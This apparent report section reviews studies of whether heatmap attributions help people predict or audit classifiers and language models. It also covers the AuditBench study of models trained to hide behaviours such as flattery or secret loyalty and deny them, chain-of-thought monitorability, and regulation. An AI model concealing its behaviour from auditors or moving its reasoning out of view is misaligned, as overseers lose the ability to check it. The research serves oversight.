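The strongest positive result comes from a task much like the wolves and huskies example at the start. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 1,150 participants studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted its answers for new images shown without heatmaps. When the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, participants who had trained without explanations predicted its answers correctly 62.9% of the time in the last session. Training with Grad-CAM raised this to 84.1%, but Input×Gradient raised it only to 67.9%.

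The benefit disappeared on ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. Accuracy was 58.8% without explanations and between 54.1% and 62.6% with them. None of the faithfulness measures that Colin and colleagues examined predicted which methods would help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a case in which uninformative heatmaps made people worse at predicting what a classifier would do, which suggests that a wrong explanation can be worse than none.

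Attribution methods differ in more than faithfulness, for example in how cluttered their heatmaps look. To isolate faithfulness, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI that classified curves by whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The study showed 200 participants heatmaps that covered that stretch completely or were shifted partly off it, and the participants predicted the AI's answers.

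| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Raising overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and no participant in those two groups scored above 75%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and even with perfect heatmaps, many participants scored close to chance. If real attributions behave similarly, a design that improves them from poor to mediocre may not help overseers. Overlap and IDSDS are different scales, but these results are a reason to be cautious about modest IDSDS gains, such as that of the B-cos ResNet-50.

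BagNet offers a test of whether exact attributions are enough for people to identify the correct answer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people heatmaps for four possible bird species and asked which was correct. When the network was right, participants chose correctly 45.6% of the time with BagNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM on a standard network. When the network was wrong, the figures were 32.0% and 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

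BagNet always predicts the species whose heatmap has the highest total. Yet when Kim and colleagues asked participants which species BagNet had predicted, participants answered correctly only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the heatmaps for the leading species looked too similar. Software could easily add up the scores, so exact attributions may be more useful for automated checks than for people looking at heatmaps.

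Participants still valued explanations. They would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. BagNet's 8.6-point loss in accuracy lies within that range. But participants also found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, so their willingness to give up accuracy is weak evidence that explanations help them. Developers could even exploit this trust. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied how much an explanation contained that could raise trust without justifying it, and reports that such content led people to support discriminatory models without good reason.

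### Other ways to inspect a language model

Overseers of language models have many other tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

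With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

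Sheshadri and colleagues tested only models with a standard architecture and did not include attributions to input tokens among the investigator's tools, so their results don't show that attribution-friendly design would fail. The results do show how well it would have to work to compete with questioning the model, which takes little effort. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes had useful evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion from it, much like the testers who saw the wrong heatmap and recommended the model anyway.

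### Should developers adopt it?

The main argument for adopting attribution-friendly design early is that developers fix a model's architecture before training, often long before anyone knows which of its decisions will need investigating. An overseer who later wants better attributions has to work with the architecture the developer chose.

The strength of this argument depends on how well developers can convert a model after training it. Arya and colleagues provide evidence that they can do this well. After a single epoch of fine-tuning, their converted image networks produced explanations resembling those of B-cos networks. The conversions of CLIP and GPT-2 XL went less smoothly. Conversion may also come too late to explain past decisions, because the converted model computes a different function. For example, if a bank's model wrongly refused a loan last year, the attributions of a copy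 converted this year may not explain that refusal.

The main argument against adoption is competition. A developer who accepts a 5% penalty in loss might have to pay for 1.4 to 2.7 times the compute to keep up with a rival who doesn't, and customers may never look at an attribution. A shared rule would remove this disadvantage among the companies that follow it, but regulators would first need evidence, which doesn't exist yet, that a particular design works in large models. A rule could also commit developers to a design that does well on one test, and developers could satisfy the rule with attributions that training has made misleading.

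These arguments don't apply equally to every design choice. Developers have little reason to refuse changes that have no drawbacks. For changes with small drawbacks, the sensible next step is to train matched pairs of language models, with and without the change, and check whether auditors find more planted faults in the modified version. Changes with large drawbacks make sense mainly for narrow tasks where the restriction does little harm, such as grading diabetic retinopathy with BagNet-33.

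Researchers have already asked developers to limit their training choices for the sake of oversight. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several competing AI companies, urged developers to preserve people's ability to monitor this reasoning. They warned that some kinds of training could make the text less informative, and that new architectures could move the reasoning out of words. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can use the text and to consider the results in training and deployment decisions.

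This shows that researchers at rival companies can at least agree to recommend oversight as a design goal. But the recommendation requires less of developers than attribution-friendly design does. Models already write readable reasoning because it helps them solve problems, so developers mainly have to preserve it. With most attribution-friendly architectures, developers would have to accept the drawbacks before knowing whether the benefit will follow.

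As of December 2026, no leading developer seems to have promised to choose an architecture for the sake of attribution. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe an architecture or an attribution method. For general-purpose models, it requires technical documentation of the architecture, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, which could help an auditor find out whether a developer trained a model to produce particular attributions.
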